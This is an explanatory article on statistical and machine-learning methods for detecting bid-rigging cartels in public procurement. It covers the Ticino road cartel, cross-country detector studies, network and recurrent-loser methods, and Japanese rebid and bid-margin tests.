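The exchangeability test checks whether two firms respond to costs in the same way. If competing firms swapped distances and backlogs, they should swap bids as well, so each of the four β coefficients should be the same for both firms. The test combines the four differences into one number, and a pair fails at the usual 5% level if that number exceeds 9.49. The two firms that met most often, in 93 rigged tenders, scored 0.33, so they passed this test, and they also passed the independence test.

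A cartel can pass both tests because neither depends on the price level. Suppose all five firms in the invented tender for a town's road agree to multiply their competitive bids by 1.45. This adds 0.37 to the logarithm of every bid. The tender's constant absorbs the increase, so the residuals and the β coefficients do not change.

The tests can also miss a cartel that squeezes all its members' bids closer together, because every firm's response to distance shrinks in the same proportion and coefficients that were equal remain equal. Something like this seems to have happened in Ticino. In Imhof's earlier regressions, doubling a firm's distance raised its bid by about 0.5% during the cartel and 1.8% afterwards, although the later figure is very imprecise.

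### What the tests found

Imhof and colleagues applied the tests to every pair of firms that had bid in at least five of the same tenders. All 103 pairs in the cartel period were colluding, so a perfect test would have flagged every pair.

| Pairs of firms that failed | Rigged tenders, 1999–2005 | Later tenders, 2005–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence | 17 of 103 (17%) | 4 of 47 (9%) |
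| Exchangeability | 34 of 103 (33%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| At least one test | 47 of 103 (46%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Neither test | 56 of 103 (54%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |

The last two rows come from the pair-by-pair results. Imhof and colleagues write in their summary that 42% of the pairs in the cartel period failed neither test, but they appear to have swapped two figures, since 42% is the share that failed exactly one.

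Imhof suggested in 2017 that an authority should treat a market as suspicious if at least half of the pairs fail one of the tests. Under that rule, the cartel would have passed and the market that replaced it would have looked suspicious. But the figures from after the collapse are weak evidence. They come from only 40 tenders, and some pairs had met just five times, which is very little data for comparing four coefficients. Six of the 14 exchangeability failures involve the same firm. In Imhof's earlier analysis of almost the same bids, which measured backlog differently, only 4 of 47 pairs (9%, rather than 54%) failed the exchangeability test after the collapse. This sample can't show how often honest firms fail the test.

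The cartel-period figures make the tests look more effective than they were. At the 5% level, about 5 of 103 competing pairs would fail each test by chance. When Imhof and colleagues corrected for the number of pairs tested, only 2 pairs failed the independence test and 18 failed the exchangeability test. They base their main results on the uncorrected figures because the correction makes it easier to miss a cartel.

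Some of the independence failures may also be a side effect of the regression. Each tender has its own constant, so the residuals in a tender add up to zero. If one firm's residual is high, the others' must be low on average. With six bidders, this produces a correlation of about −0.2 between any two of them, even if they compete. Of the 17 pairs that failed, 16 had negative correlations.

Imhof and colleagues conclude that the cartel passed because it ranked its bids by cost. In a 2017 paper, Imhof offers another explanation, that two effects of collusion cancelled out. For one pair of bidders, the residuals had a correlation of only −0.06 across 62 rigged tenders. The correlation was +0.35 in the 50 tenders that a third bidder won, where both submitted cover bids, and −0.89 in the 12 that one of them won. When Imhof looked only at tenders won by one member of the pair being tested, 24 of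 35 pairs failed the test.

The 69% failure rate partly results from how the restricted test selects tenders, so the test may be less of an improvement than it appears. A winning bid tends to have a low residual in any market, so choosing tenders that one firm of the pair won will produce negative correlations even among firms that don't collude. An authority would need to try the restricted test on competitive tenders before relying on it.

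It is also unclear how far the cartel meant to imitate competition. Its rules on cover bids show that the firms wanted to convince buyers, but the firms adopted those rules more than four years before Bajari and Ye published their tests. The simplest reading is that the firms gave work to whoever could do it cheaply because that was profitable, and this happened to defeat the tests.

### An official benchmark that followed the cartel

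Comparing the bids with the engineers' estimates would have shown nothing unusual for most of the time the cartel operated, because the engineers probably based their estimates on earlier, rigged bids. The gap of roughly 30 percentage points appeared only after the cartel collapsed. The comparison might have exposed the cartel in the first months of 1999, before the estimates reflected the rigged prices.

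Comparing Ticino's prices with those elsewhere did work, because the cartel had no influence on the price index for the rest of Switzerland. Imhof and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons between regions and independent cost estimates.

The distorted estimates also harm research. Economists usually divide bids by the engineers' estimate to compare a small repair with a large road. Imhof had only a few estimates for Ticino and advised against using them because they rose with the cartel's prices. The regression for the two tests does not need them because it includes a separate constant for each tender, but economists need them to estimate the overcharge.

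### How much the cartel cost

To estimate the overcharge, Imhof and colleagues compare inflation-adjusted bids from before and after the end of March 2005. Their main method is double machine learning, with controls for the firm, the season, the distances and backlogs, and whether a consortium made the bid. Random forests use these controls to predict how high each bid will be and how likely it is to date from the cartel period. The method then compares the two periods after removing what the controls explain. Each prediction comes from a model fitted to other bids, so the forests cannot memorize the bids they predict.

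Depending on the years included, the lowest bids were 56% to 92% higher under the cartel, and all bids were 80% to 95% higher. An ordinary regression that allows for a time trend gives 56% for the lowest bids and 45% for all bids. The headline figure of "at least 45%" is the smallest of these estimates, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 108%, so the true increase could be well below 45%.

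The researchers checked the method by pretending the cartel had begun in 2002 and comparing 2002–2004 with 1999–2001. The true difference is zero, and they found no significant effect. But the margin of error for the lowest bids was so wide that they could have missed a false difference of 50%.

A more serious problem is that none of the controls measures the size of the job. The average rigged contract was worth 1.36 million francs, and the average later contract 0.85 million. Part of that difference is the overcharge, but part may be that the canton was buying bigger jobs during the cartel, and the estimates cannot separate the two. The marker for consortia, which mainly bid for large contracts, can only partly correct for this.

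The fall in bids relative to the engineers' estimates provides a rough check, because it compares prices for the same job. Imhof puts the fall at 25% to 30%. If cartel bids were about equal to the estimates, a 25% fall implies that they had been 33% too high, and a 30% fall implies 43%. On rigged contracts worth 248 million francs, the canton's buyers would have overpaid by about 62 to 74 million, at least twice the fine that the firms avoided. Even this could be too high if the firms were again in a price war after the collapse and bid below a normal competitive price.

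### Would simpler screens have caught it?

Imhof and colleagues argue that screens based on the spread of bids "would likely have detected anomalies" in Ticino. The screens measure what the two tests ignore. The Ticino firms kept their bids in order of cost, but they bunched the cover bids together and left a gap of about 5% below them for the winner. Imhof (2017), in *Simple Statistical Screens to Detect Bid Rigging*, gives these averages:

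| Period | Coefficient of variation | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | 4.8% | 3.49 |
| 1998 (price war) | 9.6% | 1.25 |
| January 1999 to March 2005 (cartel) | 3.4% | 4.15 |
| After March 2005 | 8.9% | 0.84 |

An analyst working in 2003 would not have had the last row, which contrasts sharply with the one before it. In the first three rows, 1998 looks like the exception and 1999 like a return to normal. Imhof thinks the firms were already rigging some contracts in the mid-1990s, which is plausible but easier to see with hindsight. In 2003, the analyst would have needed figures from another canton to recognize 3.4% as low.

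Hindsight also affects the thresholds. Imhof reports that the method used in See-Gaster flags 82% of the rigged Ticino tenders, but a high rate was to be expected because its thresholds came partly from those same tenders. The thresholds did much worse on the cartels that Wallimann and colleagues studied. The Commission, where Imhof works, acknowledges in its note for the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022) that developing screens from earlier cases may look circular.

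The argument is not entirely circular, though. Economists studying highway cartels in North Carolina reported in 1985, before the Ticino cartel adopted its convention, that the coefficient of variation is lower when bidders collude. The thresholds also led the Commission to See-Gaster, a cartel it had not known about. *Detecting collusion from Nordic procurement auctions* (Aaltio, Buri and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern of clustered bids and an isolated winner in two Nordic asphalt cartels, but Huber and Imhof's method gave a significantly higher probability of collusion for the cartel period in only one of the two markets.

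Screens would therefore probably have marked Ticino as suspicious if someone had run them with a competitive market for comparison. The screens would have failed if the firms had chosen their cover bids differently. Imhof proves that the coefficient of variation, the relative distance and his other bid-distribution screens do not change if all bidders multiply their bids by the same factor. The Ticino firms could almost have done this, since each had to calculate a full bid before the meeting, but they would have had to give up the safe gap between the winning bid and the cover bids.

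Imhof thinks scaling has limits in practice, because engineers know roughly what a road should cost and would question bids that were all far too high. In Ticino, the engineers' idea of what a road should cost had risen with the cartel's prices.

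## Seventy-three European cartels: whether a detector works on new cases

A detector trained and tested on Swiss road builders may have learned how those firms collude but little about cartels elsewhere. *Public procurement cartels* (2026) is the largest test of this so far. In it, Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues collected the records of 73 proven cartels in Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. They linked these records to public data on contracts from 2004 to 2021 and trained several models to tell rigged contracts from clean ones.

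### How the researchers chose the comparison contracts

Court records list the convicted firms and the period of the cartel, but the researchers could rarely match them to individual tenders. When they searched by firm, period and buyer, they often found no contracts. So they labelled a contract rigged if a convicted firm won it during the cartel period, whatever the product, which gave 6,548 contracts. They labelled a contract clean if one of the same firms won it after the investigation began, which gave 9,068. Because the same firms appear in both groups, the model cannot tell the groups apart just by learning what kind of firm gets convicted.

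Both the rigged and the clean labels contain mistakes. If a firm rigged motorway contracts and won an honest contract for a school car park in the same year, both count as rigged. The clean label is correct only if firms stop colluding once an authority investigates them. As in the Swiss data, the clean contracts are later than the rigged ones, so a model could also tell them apart by other changes over time. When the researchers added contracts from before each cartel began as clean examples, the results were similar.

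Most of these countries do not publish losing bids, so the researchers could not compute the coefficient of variation or the relative distance. They used cruder signs, including the price relative to the buyer's estimate, the number of bids, subcontracting, joint bids, and the number of buyers and product markets a firm dealt with. They also measured how far prices departed from Benford's law, the tendency of numbers in many natural datasets to begin with 1 more often than with any other digit. The models also received each firm's size and sector.

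The best model, a random forest, gave high risk scores to firms whose tenders drew either very few or very many bids. Fazekas and colleagues attribute this to bid suppression, which lowers the number of bids, and cover bidding, which can raise it. A detector trained only on cartels that used cover bids could therefore give a low risk score to a tender with a single bid.

### Why the accuracy falls

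The researchers tested the models in three ways, each harder than the last. The table gives the results for the random forest. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen rigged contract scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Contracts held back for testing | Accuracy | AUC | Clean contracts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of contracts | 84% | 0.90 | 12% |
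| All contracts of some cartels | 72% | 0.66 | 43% |
| All contracts of one country | 69% | 0.58 | 20% |

When the researchers trained and tested a model on one cartel alone, as most earlier studies had done, accuracy reached 93% to 97%. But the model had seen how that cartel behaved, as with the random splits of the Swiss tenders. The 84% has a milder form of the same problem, because the researchers kept each firm's contracts from a single year together, but a firm's 2012 contracts could be in the training data and its 2013 contracts in the test data. The result is useful to an authority that has already found a cartel and wants to know which other contracts the cartel rigged.

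The second row is the relevant one for an authority looking for unknown cartels. About 58% of the labelled contracts are clean, so calling every contract clean would give 58% accuracy. The random forest is 26 percentage points more accurate than that on further contracts of known cartels, but only 14 points more accurate on new cartels. Its false positive rate is a bigger problem. If 5% of contracts were rigged and the model caught all of them while wrongly flagging 43% of the rest, only 11% of the contracts it flagged would be rigged.

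The result in the third row is weaker still. Calling every contract clean would be right 63% of the time, averaged equally over the seven countries, so 69% is a small gain. A different algorithm, gradient boosting, reached 71% accuracy and an AUC of 0.60. Fazekas and colleagues conclude from the results on held-out countries that the models learned general patterns of collusion, but an AUC this close to 0.5 supports only a weak version of that claim. The test is also uneven, because 71% of the rigged contracts are Spanish, which leaves a model tested on Spain with few rigged examples to learn from.

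The researchers then applied the random forest to all 3.3 million contracts in the seven countries and concluded that about a third had gone to firms engaging in potentially collusive behaviour. The average score was 44%. But 42% of the training contracts were rigged, so an uninformative model would give every contract 42%. The scores therefore depend heavily on the mix of examples in the training data. The top third of contracts scored above 64%. If only 5% of all contracts were rigged, a score of 64% would correspond to about an 11% probability that a contract was rigged.

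### Moving a model to another country

Roads, buyers and bidding rules differ between countries, and a difference in rules alone can make a screen fail. Huber, Imhof and Ishii tested this in 2022 with Swiss cartels and a construction cartel in the Japanese prefecture of Okinawa. Models trained and tested on Japanese tenders classified 88% to 97% of them correctly, and models trained on both countries' tenders classified 88% to 93% correctly. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers applied a model trained on one country to the other, because competitive Japanese bids resembled rigged Swiss ones. Hermstrüwer and Imhof explain that Japanese rules set upper and lower limits on bids, which push honest bids closer together.

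Hermstrüwer and Imhof compiled nearly 30,000 bids from Switzerland, Finland, Sweden, Japan, Brazil and the United States, held back one jurisdiction at a time, and trained models on the rest. The models correctly classified nearly 90% of the Finnish bids and more than 75% of the Swedish and Swiss ones. Using only screens computed one tender at a time, they classified 76% of the Finnish bids correctly, and adding each firm's average behaviour over many auctions raised this to nearly 90%. Some of those averages cover all the auctions in the data, including later ones that an authority screening a live market would not yet have seen.

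The models failed when the product changed. Oil-infrastructure contracts in Brazil are large and varied, so honest bids for them differ widely, and the models classified a cartel's bids as competitive. They did worse than chance on the Ohio school milk cartel of the 1980s. Its members mostly divided up the customers and held back bids, which left few bids to measure.

### Who bids with whom

Cartel members tend to meet the same firms again and again, and a detector can use this. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, treat each tender as a point in a network and link tenders that share bidders. The strength of the link between tenders i and j is

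strength = (bidders in both tenders / bidders in either tender) × e^(−(tᵢ − tⱼ)² / λ)

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the dates of the tenders and λ is a number the model learns, which sets how quickly the link fades with time. If firms A, B, C, D and E bid in one tender and A, B, C and F in another on the same day, they share three of six firms and the strength is 0.5. The model turns the strengths into weights that add up to one, and then mixes each tender's screens with those of its neighbours, twice over. If an outsider's stray bid makes one rigged tender look competitive, its neighbours can correct the impression.

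The researchers trained the model on seven of eight Swiss and Okinawan markets, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this for each market. Average accuracy was 91%, compared with 76% for an ensemble that used the screens alone. When they added markets from Brazil, Finland and Sweden, the averages fell to 84% and 74%.

The 91% somewhat overstates how accurate the network would be on a new market. The researchers tried dozens of settings, whose average accuracy ranged from 79% to 91%, and reported the one that did best on the held-out markets. An authority screening a new market has no verdicts to help it choose a setting. The setting that did best on eight markets scored 83% on eleven, which is a fairer guide. The network still seems to help, since even the lowest average, 79%, is above the ensemble's 76%.

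Part of the gain may also come from how the tenders were labelled. In most of these markets, a tender counts as rigged if it falls within the cartel period, so tenders close in time usually have the same label. A model that combines each tender with others close in time will tend to reproduce those labels, even for contracts the cartel members left open to competition.

Imhof and colleagues attribute some of the remaining errors to wrong labels. In one Swiss market, the model classified as competitive 76 of the 262 tenders labelled rigged, and the cartel members may have competed for some of them. In one Okinawan market, it flagged 36 of the 143 tenders labelled clean, and Huber, Imhof and Ishii had already suspected that rigging continued there after the investigation. The Swiss explanation is stronger because it rests on what investigators found. The suspicion about Okinawa came from another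 model that used bid screens, and the two models could make the same mistake.

In the Ohio milk market, the network model flagged 44 of 200 rigged tenders (22%) and 186 of 692 clean ones (27%), so a flagged tender was, if anything, less likely to be rigged than an unflagged one.

### Who keeps losing to whom

A cartel that depends on cover bids needs firms willing to lose, and records of who won and lost can reveal those firms even when the losing prices are missing. Villamil and Kertész (2026), in *Recurrent losers*, looked for pairs of winners and willing losers in 200,065 contracts that district offices of the Philippine public works department awarded from 2017 to 2025.

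For each pair of firms that met in at least three tenders at the same office, Villamil and Kertész counted how often one won when the other also bid. They compared this with what would happen if every bidder in a tender had the same chance of winning. If two firms met three times in tenders with 15 bidders each, the chance that a particular one would win all three is (1/15)³, or about 1 in 3,400. With three bidders in each tender, it is 1 in 27, which proves little when a researcher tests 245,368 relationships. After correcting for the number of tests, they were left with 8,728 suspicious relationships. In one office, two firms both bid in 171 tenders, and one won 164 while the other won none.

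The method needs no convicted cartels for training, so labels cannot distort it. Its weakness is that it assumes firms have equal chances of winning. A firm with lower costs or a nearby asphalt plant will beat the same rivals repeatedly without any agreement, as the low-cost Ticino firms might have done. Villamil and Kertész acknowledge this, but note that 431 firms were habitual winners at one office and habitual losers at another in the same region, which a fixed cost advantage does not easily explain. The method can also miss cartels whose members take turns winning, because each member may then win about as often as expected by chance.

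Official investigations provide a rough check. The department has referred three of its offices to the competition authority for suspected bid rigging, and two are among the twelve offices with the largest share of tenders in which a habitual loser bid against its usual winner. The third office's share is 27%, close to the 26% average for other offices with suspicious pairs. Three offices are too few to establish an error rate, and a referral does not establish that bids were rigged.

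### Railway tenders with no known answer

Authorities want to use these detectors in markets where nobody knows which tenders are rigged. Wallimann, Wegelin and Sticher (2022), in *Machine-learning based approaches to detect cartels in railway-infrastructure procurement*, applied detectors in this way for the Swiss Federal Railways. They trained models on 1,057 tenders from the See-Gaster, Graubünden and Ticino cases, and these classified about 80% of them correctly in testing. A single rule, flagging any tender with a coefficient of variation below 5.3%, did as well as the complicated models.

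They then applied the models to 1,206 railway tenders, mostly from 2015 to 2021. The models flagged between 2.4% and 10.8% of them, depending on the algorithm and the threshold, and the researchers saw no major sign of bid rigging. The random forest did flag two groups of firms in more than 20% of the tenders they had in common, but there were few such tenders.

The random forest's error rates on road-building tenders do not apply to railways. In testing, it wrongly flagged about 19% of clean road-building tenders at the usual threshold of 0.5. At that rate, it would have flagged about 19% of railway tenders even if there were no cartel, but it flagged only 8.5%. An estimate of the share of rigged tenders from these figures would be negative. Honest railway bids must therefore vary more than honest road bids, or differ in some other way. A railway cartel's bids might also vary more, in which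 case the model would miss it.

The researchers also had to leave out 612 of the original 1,818 tenders, because some screens need at least three bids. Bid suppression would be most likely to show up in those tenders.

### When "clean" means only "not caught"

In all these studies except the Philippine one, some tenders labelled clean may belong to undetected cartels. Statisticians call such data positive and unlabelled, because the known cases are all positive and the rest could be either.

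Let x stand for a tender's features, such as the spread of its bids, and let the label be 1 if an authority has proved rigging. If authorities never convict the innocent, a tender can have the label only if it was rigged, so

P(label=1|x) = P(label=1|rigged, x) · P(rigged|x)

A model trained on the labels estimates the left-hand side, but an authority wants P(rigged|x). If cartels with every kind of bid pattern are equally likely to be caught, the middle term is the same number c for every x, and the formula becomes

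P(label=1|x) = c · P(rigged|x)

The model's probabilities are then all too low by the same factor, and the analyst can correct them by dividing by c. Even without knowing c, an authority could trust the ranking and start with the highest scores. But this works only if the caught cartels are a random draw from all cartels.

Suppose the bids are bunched together in 2,000 of 10,000 tenders and well spread in the other 8,000. Careless cartels rigged 400 (20%) of the bunched tenders, and careful cartels rigged 800 (10%) of the well-spread ones. Authorities catch 180 of the 1,200 rigged tenders, so c is 15% overall. The table compares two ways they might have caught those 180.

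| | Bunched bids | Spread bids |
|---|---|---|
| True share rigged | 20% | 10% |
| *Both kinds equally likely to be caught* | | |
| Tenders labelled rigged | 60 (3%) | 120 (1.5%) |
| Estimate after dividing by 15% | 20% | 10% |
| *Careless cartels four times as likely to be caught* | | |
| Tenders labelled rigged | 120 (6%) | 60 (0.75%) |
| Estimate after dividing by 15% | 40% | 5% |

In the second case, the correction gives the right total of 1,200 rigged tenders but places 800 of them among the bunched bids, when only 400 belong there. An authority could not detect this mistake from the labels. It would think bunched bids eight times as risky as spread ones, when they are only twice as risky, and would neglect the careful cartels.

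The analyst must also estimate c. Elkan and Noto, who introduced this correction in 2008, proposed averaging the model's output over the known positive cases. This works only if the features leave no doubt about whether a case is positive. In the example, even bunched bids are innocent 80% of the time, so the method would estimate c at 2% instead of 15%.

For the 73 European cartels, even the first step is doubtful, because some contracts labelled rigged were probably honest. The contracts labelled clean come from firms that had just been investigated, which should reduce the number of hidden cartels among them. The 3.3 million contracts to which the researchers applied the model have no such safeguard.

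### What discovered cartels reveal about the rest

Estimates of how many cartels escape detection are based on the cartels that were caught. Bryant and Eckard estimated in 1991 that the chance of US authorities catching a price-fixing cartel in a given year was at most 13% to 17%. Combe and co-authors (2008) put the figure for the European Union at about 13%. These are the main sources for the usual range of 10% to 20%.

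Both estimates rely on how long the discovered cartels had lasted. If a cartel faces the same risk of discovery every year and ends only when an authority finds it, an average life of 6.7 years implies a yearly risk of 1/6.7, or 15%. But cartels also collapse on their own, when members quarrel or a new firm enters. Suppose that each year 5% are discovered and 10% collapse. Then 15% still end each year, so the average life is again 6.7 years, and it is the same for discovered cartels as for the rest. The duration gives the sum of the two risks, so 15% is only an upper limit on the yearly risk of discovery.

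The two cases imply very different amounts of hidden collusion. Suppose authorities discover ten cartels a year. If cartels end only through discovery, about 67 are active at any time. If collapse is twice as common as discovery, 200 are active, and two-thirds of all cartels end undiscovered. The files on discovered cartels would look the same in both cases. The worst-case bounds on rigged tenders have the same kind of gap.

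Harrington and Wei (2017) examined when the lifespans of discovered cartels are a fair guide to those of all cartels. The lifespans are a fair guide if all cartels face the same risks. If the risks vary, discovered cartels may have had longer or shorter lives than the rest, depending on which risk varies.

Suppose, for example, that careless and careful cartels form equally often, and that each year 10% of each kind collapse and authorities discover 20% of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones. Authorities eventually find two-thirds of the careless cartels and one-sixth of the careful ones, so 80% of the convictions in a detector's training data are of careless cartels. But careful cartels last 8.3 years on average and careless ones 3.3, so 71% of the cartels active at any moment are careful.

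Fazekas and colleagues acknowledge that careful cartels may be missing from their data. They trained their model on some caught cartels, and it reached 72% accuracy on others that had also been caught. Its accuracy on cartels that no authority has found is unknown, and probably lower if those cartels disguise their bids better.

### What authorities run today

Of 27 competition authorities surveyed in 2016, 15 said they did some screening. The OECD notes that authorities rarely publish how well their screens work, and that some have abandoned screens they once used.

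Brazil's system, Cérebro ("brain"), combines statistical tests with searches of the bid documents. It looks for bid rotation, needless losing bids, similar wording in rival firms' bids, and suspicious metadata in the files they submit. Wording and metadata do not depend on prices, so they can expose a cartel that spreads out its cover bids if one firm typed all of them. The authority opened its first investigation based on Cérebro in 2018.

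Russia's competition authority has a system called Antikartel, created in 2025, whose AI component came into use in 2026. In October 2026 the authority opened its first case in which the system had itself found the signs of collusion, according to Российская газета's *ФАС впервые возбудила дело о картеле с помощью ИИ* (2026). The authority suspects two companies of faking competition for contracts to maintain school and nursery buildings near Moscow, but has not proved their guilt. The system had already helped to uncover an 8-billion-rouble cartel in September, as Герцен (2026) reports in an article of the same title.

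CNews' *В России ИИ начал искать картельные сговоры при госзакупках* (2026) reports 12 cases opened with the help of the AI, 31 investigations in progress and 117 files under further checks. A hit rate can't be calculated from these figures because they omit how many tenders the system flagged and how many of the resulting cases ended in a proven cartel. Korea's BRIAS has the same gap, with 16 punished cases but no published count of flags that led nowhere.

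Even a complete record of flags would not reveal the cartels a system missed, since investigators would have to look at tenders it had not flagged. Fazekas and colleagues recommend that authorities retrain their models on the results of new investigations to keep up with changes in cartels' behaviour. If authorities also use the models to choose which tenders to investigate, however, most new convictions will be of cartels that resemble those already caught. Retraining would then make the models more confident about a kind of cartel they can already detect, unless some cases still come from informants, complaints or random checks.

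## Japanese public works: tests that need no convicted cartels

In 1997 Sakae Hirashima, a former executive of the construction company Obayashi, sent the Japan Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition authority, a report that implicated more than 150 construction firms. He claimed to have helped divide up projects worth more than $50 billion in 1996 alone. The Commission did not press charges against him or any firm he named. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2014) recount the episode in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* and add that the Commission brought only four cases, against about 90 firms, over the national construction projects of 2003 to 2006. Those cases would have provided few examples for training a model to detect collusion.

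Kawai, Nakabayashi and their co-authors worked out how a competing firm would bid, then looked for bids that no competing firm would submit. Their tests need no labels, so it does not matter which cartels the Commission happened to catch, but they do depend on an assumption about how honest firms behave. Bajari and Ye's tests, which most of the Ticino firms passed, also start from how a competing firm would bid, but they assume that each firm's costs are private and independent of its rivals' costs. The Japanese tests allow costs to move together and firms to know a good deal about one another.

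### The same firm stays lowest

Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation bought construction work through sealed bids with a secret reserve price. The lowest bidder won if its bid met the reserve price. If no bid did, the ministry announced the lowest bid, without naming the bidder or revealing the other bids, and asked the same firms to bid again, typically 30 minutes later. The reserve price stayed the same and secret. A third round could follow, and after that the ministry negotiated with the lowest bidder. About 20% of the 42,561 auctions in the 2014 paper went to a second round, and about 3% went to a third.

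In the 8,089 second-round auctions with at least five bidders, the lowest bidder from the first round was lowest again 96.7% of the time. The second-lowest bidder from the first round became the lowest in only 1.6% of these auctions and stayed second-lowest in only 27%. So the order of the losing bidders changed a great deal within half an hour, but the lowest bidder rarely changed.

The lowest bidder might have had the lowest costs. To check this, Kawai and Nakabayashi looked at auctions in which the two lowest first-round bids were less than 1% of the reserve price apart. Firms that bid nearly the same amount should have similar costs on average, and which of them bid slightly lower should be nearly random. They then did the same for the second- and third-lowest bidders.

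| First-round bids less than 1% apart | Auctions | Order reversed in round two | Tied in round two | Order unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and second-lowest bidder | 2,160 | 49 (2.3%) | 7 (0.3%) | 2,104 (97.4%) |
| Second- and third-lowest bidder | 5,218 | 2,077 (39.8%) | 478 (9.2%) | 2,663 (51.0%) |

If luck had decided the order in the first row, it would have reversed in about 1,080 auctions. Kawai and Nakabayashi report reversals in 49% of cases in the second row, but they count ties as reversals. Without ties the figure is 44%, which suggests that cost differences still matter slightly among bids this close, but they cannot matter enough to explain 2.3%.

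The ministry's announcement makes the first row even stranger. Suppose the two lowest bids are 1,000 and 1,001. The firm that bid 1,000 learns only that it was lowest, while the firm that bid 1,001 learns that a rival is just below it. The second firm therefore knows that a slightly more aggressive bid will probably put it in front, and if it is competing, it should win the second round at least half the time.

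Firms that do not know each other's bids should also win narrowly about as often as they lose narrowly. Among auctions in which the two lowest first-round bids were within 5% of each other, the second-lowest bidder lost the second round by less than 1% of the reserve price in about 16% of cases, but beat the first-round leader by any margin in only 1.7%.

One possible defence is that the second-lowest bidder was already near its cost and did not want the job for less. Kawai and Nakabayashi therefore looked at auctions that went to a third round in which this firm cut its bid substantially. A firm that could afford the lower price in the third round could also have afforded to undercut the leader in the second, but these firms almost never did.

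Japanese court rulings on earlier cartels fit this pattern. In those cartels, typically only the designated winner paid to estimate the cost of a project, and it would often tell the others what it planned to bid in each of the three rounds. A firm that has not estimated the cost could lose money if it wins by accident, so it has its own reason to bid above the designated winner.

The researchers then tested each firm separately. They measured how abruptly the second-round results change between narrow wins and narrow losses for the second-lowest bidder, and compared this with how much the second- and third-lowest bidders' rebids vary relative to each other. Under competition, the change should be smoother when rebids are less predictable. In 2014 about 1,000 firms failed the test at the 95% confidence level. Those firms had won about 7,600 projects worth $8.6 billion, and the researchers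 estimated that taxpayers would have saved about $721 million without collusion.

The published version, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022), again reports that more than 1,000 firms failed the test. These firms had won about 15,000 projects, or 37% of the total, which is roughly double the share in the earlier version. The two versions use nearly the same auctions, so the share evidently depends on how the researchers construct the test. Neither share measures how many projects were rigged, because a firm that rigged some tenders and competed in others adds all its contracts to the total, and a 95% test can flag up to one competing firm in twenty by chance.

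As a check, Kawai and Nakabayashi applied the method to the roughly 90 firms that the Commission had prosecuted. As in the full data, the leader almost always stayed in front, while second and third place changed freely. This confirms that known cartels produce the pattern. It is weaker evidence that competing firms do not, because there was no group of firms known to be honest. The best substitute is the contest for second place in the same auctions.

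### Hardly any bids just above the winner's

The rebid test works only where a buyer keeps its reserve price secret and asks for new bids. A more general test compares bids within a single round. *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021; published in *Econometrica* in 2022) used about 78,000 of the ministry's auctions from 2001 to 2006, and about 7,100 auctions that 14 municipalities held with a public reserve price between 2004 and 2018.

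Each bid's margin is the bid minus the lowest rival bid, divided by the reserve price, so it is negative for a winner and positive for a loser. Across all bids, the margins cluster near zero, but their distribution dips at zero itself. Losing bids were often within a few per cent of the winning bid but seldom just above it.

Such a gap is suspicious because the winner could have charged more. Let b be a firm's bid, c its cost, and D(b) its chance of winning with that bid. Its expected profit is (b − c) · D(b). If the firm is competing, raising its bid to b′ must not increase its expected profit:

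(b − c) · D(b) ≥ (b′ − c) · D(b′)

Moving the terms with c to the right gives

b · D(b) − b′ · D(b′) ≥ c · [D(b) − D(b′)]

A higher bid cannot win more often, so the bracket is zero or more. The cost cannot be negative either. The right-hand side is therefore at least zero, and

b′ · D(b′) ≤ b · D(b)

Whatever a competing firm's costs are, bidding 1% higher must reduce its chance of winning by at least about 1% of what it was. In economists' terms, the elasticity of demand must be −1 or lower.

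Suppose firm A from the invented tender for a town's road, with a cost of 900 and a bid of 950, in thousands of euros, bids in 1,000 such tenders. It wins 200 and earns 50 on each, or 10,000 in all. In only one of the 200 was the next bid less than 1% above its own. Had it bid 959.5 every time, it would have won 199 tenders and earned 59.5 on each, or about 11,840, which is 18% more. No cost can explain its bids, because even if the work cost nothing, it would have gained from the increase, as 199 × 959.5 is more than 200 × 950.

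The test is lenient because an investigator who does not know a firm's costs has to accept any bid that some cost could justify. A would pass if bidding 1% more would have lost it two of its 200 wins, because a firm with no costs would then have been right not to raise its bid. With A's actual cost of 900, bidding 1% more would have raised its profit unless it lost at least 32 wins.

A real firm bids according to what it believes about its chances of winning, and no database records those beliefs. Chassang and colleagues therefore assume that firms' beliefs are right on average, which is plausible where firms bid often and the buyer publishes all the bids afterwards. The share of auctions that a set of bids would have won at a 1% higher price is then close to the firms' average belief about their chances at that price. But the analyst may select auctions only by something the firm knew when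 it bid, such as the city, the industry or its own bid. If the analyst selected only auctions that the firm won, as Imhof did in his restricted test for Ticino, the share would no longer be a reliable estimate of the average belief.

### Explaining both a gap and a crowd

The researchers learn more from the data by also considering lower bids. In the city of Tsuchiura, for example, where an earlier study had found evidence of collusion before October 2009, firms won 22.6% of the auctions they entered. If they had bid 2% less, they would have won 66.2%.

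Suppose a firm's cost is 95% of its bid. Its expected profit is 5% × 22.6%, or 1.1% of the bid. If it cut the bid by 2%, its expected profit would be 3% × 66.2%, or 2.0% of the original bid. The cut raises expected profit unless the cost is at least 97% of the original bid, so only a firm with a very thin margin had a good reason not to make it.

High costs can therefore explain why firms did not bid lower, but low costs are what make it least attractive to bid higher. In Tsuchiura, a bid 0.08% higher would have won practically as often. Considering both kinds of change at once leaves much less room for innocent explanations. Chassang and colleagues express the result as the largest share of bids that could be competitive, at 95% confidence:

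| Alternative bids considered in Tsuchiura | Largest share of bids that could be competitive |
|---|---|
| 0.08% higher | 87% |
| 0.08% higher, and just low enough to break ties | 86% |
| 0.08% higher, just low enough to break ties, and 2% lower | 40% |

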